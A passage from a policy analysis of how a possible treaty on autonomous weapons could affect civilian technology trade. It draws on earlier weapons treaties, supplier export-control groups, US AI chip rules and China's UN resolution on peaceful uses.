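Governments can still address these risks. The November mandate leaves the content of the instrument open, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

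The simplest remedy would be a clause stating that nothing in the instrument restricts the development, sale or use of technology for peaceful purposes. A government could not then claim that the instrument obliged it to refuse an order for farming technology. It could still refuse under its own export law, and a company could still refuse for commercial reasons. The clause would protect buyers better if it were in a binding part of the instrument rather than a preamble, and if it specified whether "peaceful purposes" include mine clearance by an army's robots.

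Negotiators could also confirm that the definition excludes unarmed products and separate components. The December text already implies this for unarmed products, so that part should be easy to accept, and stating it would give the compliance manager something to rely on. India's working paper of May 2025 goes further and would exclude a system's "constituent technology and technological inputs" from regulation. That would protect trade more firmly, but the instrument could not then address a company that knowingly supplied parts for an unlawful weapon.

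A compromise would be a transfer clause that forbids the sale of a component only if the seller knew that the buyer intended it for a prohibited weapon. Ordinary sales to farmers would remain legal, but a seller might still worry that a prosecutor would later claim it knew of a prohibited use. The clause could reduce that worry by treating an honest check of the buyer's stated use as enough to comply.

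Governments could address politicised refusals by promising to give reasons when they deny a licence for civilian use, to decide within a fixed time and to consult the buyer's government on request. These promises would help importers more than a general statement about peaceful uses, because they would give importers a decision they could challenge. They are also the remedy supplier governments are most likely to resist, since they would limit those governments' discretion over exports, and any one supplier could block them in the CCW.

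Because testing is costly, poorer states should get practical help, such as shared test sites, model review procedures and training for government lawyers, so that they can meet their duties without building everything themselves. They would still have to negotiate for access to the manufacturer's source code.

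## What earlier weapons treaties and export controls did to civilian technology

The nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties regulate materials that power stations, vaccine makers and dye works also need, and their parties have argued over access to them for half a century. The CCW's protocols on blinding lasers and landmines, which regulate finished weapons, have caused very little argument of that kind.

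### Treaties on materials with civilian uses

Some ballpoint inks contain thiodiglycol, and one chemical reaction turns it into mustard gas. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Treaties against these weapons therefore have to cover civilian industry. International inspectors check nuclear plants and commercial chemical works, although the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors. Countries that did not yet have such industries wanted assurance that they could still build them, and each treaty provides it.

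| Treaty | Promise on peaceful uses | Where "hampering" appears |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Article IV: an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" | Article III(3): safeguards must avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Article X(1): the same exchange, for peaceful uses of biological agents and toxins | Article X(2): the same duty, for the whole convention |
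| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Article XI(2): the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and information, and no trade restrictions between parties that conflict with the treaty | Article XI(1): the same duty, for the whole convention |

The word "hamper" in Guiding Principle (j) almost certainly comes from these clauses. The treaty versions are stronger because they bind the parties and add a duty to share. But "fullest possible" does not specify how much the parties must share, and none of the three treaties obliges a particular supplier to fill a particular order.

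### The dispute over supplier groups

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Australia Group followed in 1985, after Iraq attacked Iranian troops with chemical weapons and investigators found that Iraq had bought some of the ingredients from Western firms. The group has about forty members and no founding treaty. Its members agree on a list of chemicals, organisms and equipment, and each requires export licences for them under its own law. They also tell one another which sales they have refused, and consult before selling something that another member has turned down.

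Many developing states call this discriminatory. A country can join the Chemical Weapons Convention, admit its inspectors and still be refused by a group it does not belong to and cannot appeal to. These states also remember that in August 1992, when the convention was almost finished, Australia told the negotiators that the group's members would review their controls, with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied. The convention took effect in 1997, and the group still has its controls.

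Members reply that the same treaties forbid them to help anyone acquire these weapons, and that a government can't know what it is helping with unless exporters have to ask permission. Since 2004 the UN Security Council has required every state to control such exports. This supports licensing, but it doesn't explain why forty governments should write the lists without the others. Developing states have long wanted a body within the Biological Weapons Convention to deal with cooperation under Article X. In 2024, more than fifty years after that treaty opened for signature, a General Assembly draft welcomed "the proposal" for such a body, which still had not been set up.

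### What refusals cost, and whether they worked

The total harm these refusals have done to developing countries is hard to measure, because governments keep most licence decisions confidential and buyers who expect a refusal often don't apply. Individual cases are clearer, and some of the best known involve India. In the late 1980s, India wanted a Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, but the United States would sell it only a less powerful model than it had asked for. India founded its own supercomputing centre in 1988 and had a working machine by 1991.

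Rocket engines took much longer. India had arranged for the Soviet Union to sell it cryogenic engines, which burn very cold liquid fuel, and the know-how to make them. The United States objected on missile-control grounds and imposed sanctions in 1992. Russia then sold the engines but withheld the know-how, and India did not successfully fly its own version until 2014. Such engines make poor missiles because crews have to load the fuel shortly before launch, so the refusal mainly hurt India's satellite programme. It slowed progress in India without slowing rocketry elsewhere, though India's own engineering failures caused some of the delay.

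Export controls have also slowed some weapons programs, though they seem to delay determined governments more often than they stop them. Argentina gave up its Condor II ballistic missile in the early 1990s after suppliers cut off parts, although American pressure and a shortage of money also contributed. Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the controls, Pakistan partly by buying components piecemeal from European firms.

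### Treaties on finished weapons

The CCW's parties adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995 (Doswald-Beck, 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). It bans the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and forbids the parties to transfer them to anyone (United Nations, 1995, *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). It does not ban other military lasers, even if one blinds a soldier by accident, but armies must take precautions against this. The protocol does not prevent states from developing or stockpiling blinding lasers, and it has no verification system, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. It places no duties on companies that make lasers for hospitals or factories.

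Civilian lasers have done well since the protocol. US regulators approved the first laser for correcting short sight in the same month, October 1995, and surgeons have since used lasers on millions of eyes. The protocol may still have slowed the industry, since nobody knows how fast it would have grown otherwise. But the ban put no duties on civilian firms, so Article 36's claim that it had no impact is probably right.

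Exporters of some powerful lasers need licences because the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees on lists of arms and dual-use goods, lists those lasers based on their technical performance. Wassenaar's separate munitions list has an entry for blinding lasers that uses almost the same words as Protocol IV. Export law thus adopted the treaty's definition for a narrow military item, not for lasers in general.

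Under Article 11 of the CCW's 1996 rules on landmines, Amended Protocol II, parties commit to the fullest possible exchange of mine-clearance equipment and information, and must not impose "undue restrictions" on clearance equipment for humanitarian purposes. Governments that want a peaceful-uses clause in an autonomous weapons protocol can cite this as a binding precedent from the same convention. The precedent is limited, because Article 11 covers tools for removing mines, not the electronics that mines share with other products, and each supplier decides what counts as undue. A similar clause for autonomous weapons might help a country buy drone-jamming equipment, but not crop-spraying drones.

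### Why software weakens the comparison

The autonomous weapons texts are much closer to Protocol IV than to the chemical treaty. They describe an assembled weapon and do not list its components or require factory inspections. If they worked as Protocol IV has, they would do little harm to civilian AI.

However, governments could ban blinding lasers because few armies had any use for them, whereas many armies want autonomous weapons. Much of what makes a drone autonomous is software, and an engineer can copy a recognition program in seconds. Inspectors cannot count those copies the way they can weigh a stock of thiodiglycol. A ban on transferring finished weapons would also not cover a buyer who retrained a recognition program at home, as the imagined Zambian maker of attack drones did.

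Export controls have the same difficulty with software. Wassenaar's rules exempt software in the public domain, so a government can do little about code that anyone can download. In January 2025 the United States created a control on the weights of some AI models, the numbers a model learns in training, and removed it in November 2026. Governments worried about the spread of autonomous weapons are therefore likely to concentrate on hardware, such as chips and sensors, which hospitals and farmers also buy.

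Hardware is also difficult to control. In 2022 Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined Iranian drones from the war in Ukraine and found that most of their components came from American companies, although Iran had been under sanctions for decades. Many of the parts were ordinary commercial electronics, and a control strict enough to stop them would also have stopped much legitimate trade.

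### Controls already in force

Export control lists keep growing even though there is no treaty on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the European Commission added some advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to the goods that need an EU export licence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update followed 2025 decisions by Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

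The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 states founded in 1987, covers drones. Members are supposed to refuse almost all exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A lower category, for which governments decide case by case, includes drones that can fly themselves and spray more than 20 litres of liquid, which can include pesticides for crop dusting, according to the regime's notes. Large crop-spraying drones are therefore already on an export list, because members fear that someone could use them to spray a chemical or biological agent.

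Farmers may never notice the Missile Technology Control Regime's limits on drone exports, because the biggest makers of agricultural drones are Chinese and China is not a member. China has, however, required export licences for some drones and drone parts since 2023. The United States has made large military drones easier to sell. In September 2025 it announced that it would review these sales the way it reviews sales of fighter aircraft, without the regime's usual presumption of refusal.

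The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and its export policy has become stricter since then. A wider scheme of January 2025 would have required licences across most of the world, but the Trump administration never enforced it. The rule that replaced it took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, as well as to countries in older restricted groups, including China, Egypt and Pakistan.

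The rule also covers computing power that customers rent over the internet. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, in any country, will give companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading model of 2023. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), this is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

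The US commerce secretary cited a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in the five newly listed countries would divert chips elsewhere (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) criticises the rule for not explaining why Brazil is listed, and suggests that the reason is a project under construction at the port of Pecém, where TikTok has planned a data centre. The rule exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States, so an American cloud company could equip a data centre in São Paulo without the licence that a Brazilian competitor would need.

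Export licensing of advanced chips is the clearest current example of the harm developing countries fear, and it is unrelated to autonomous weapons. It is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects, which will probably be greatest in middle-income countries that are building data centres. Kenya and Zambia do not need a licence, and they have few advanced chips mainly because the chips and the electricity to run them are expensive.

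### China's resolution on peaceful uses

In 2021 China and 26 co-sponsors, including Cuba, Pakistan and Russia, brought a resolution on export controls to the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions do not bind states. *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (resolution 76/234) expresses concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. It urges states not to maintain restrictions that conflict with their obligations and calls for control arrangements to be open to all states. It passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, according to the Assembly's voting record.

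The resolution's sponsors argue that every state has a right to technology for peaceful purposes, and that universal treaties are a fairer way to prevent proliferation than lists drawn up by a few suppliers. Western governments answer that the existing treaties and their agencies already provide for cooperation. They say the resolution treats export controls as a barrier to trade, when a licence often makes an exporter willing to sell. Both sides can find support in the text because it also says that nobody should misuse peaceful purposes for proliferation, which a supplier can accept while continuing to refuse licences.

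The Assembly adopted a second version in December 2022. By 2024 the sponsors had softened one demand, asking for control arrangements to be "inclusive" instead of open to everyone, but they had added a criticism of "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions that one country imposes alone. The First Committee approved the 2024 version by 102 votes to 53, with 25 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024).

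Some members of supplier groups voted for that resolution, including Russia and South Africa, which both belong to Wassenaar. India, which argues strongly for access in Geneva, abstained and voted against two paragraphs, one criticising export restrictions and one proposing further talks and possible guiding principles. This may be partly because India joined Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the missile regime between 2016 and 2018 and now helps write their control lists. Its rivalry with China may also have mattered. All five countries that the United States added to its chip rule in 2026 had voted for the resolution.

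The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons has different leaders. Of the seven governments that pressed for negotiations before the CCW's 2026 conference, only Brazil voted for China's text in 2024. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand voted against it, and Mexico and Panama abstained. Many states support both causes, but the European governments pushing hardest for weapons rules are unlikely to accept a broad challenge to export controls in return.

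Neither the 2021 nor the 2024 text mentions AI. China's foreign ministry linked the resolution to AI when the Assembly adopted a fourth version in early December 2026. Guo Jiakun, a ministry spokesman, said that AI was advancing quickly while the gap between rich and poor countries widened, according to *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Guo accused unnamed countries of abusing export controls to build a technological "iron curtain". He said the resolution had again passed by a large margin.

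### What a weapons treaty would change

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably leave most of these controls as they are. The United States restricts chips because it does not want Chinese companies to train advanced AI with them, and it would still have that reason after any agreement in Geneva. The missile regime would still list large spraying drones.

A treaty could add to existing export controls if it included a transfer clause like the one in the December 2025 rolling text. Export authorities might just copy the treaty's description of the weapon into their control lists, as they did with blinding lasers, but they could also list components, as they have for chemical weapons.

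Replacing existing controls would be much harder. Suppliers would have to stop requiring licences for exports to treaty members, and the Australia Group's members did not do so after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Joining a treaty can still protect a country's access to some goods, since parties to the Convention may not sell thiodiglycol and similar chemicals to countries outside it. The autonomous weapons texts include no such benefit. Even a firm promise of access would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, which controls the sale of the most advanced chips, would probably not be one of them.
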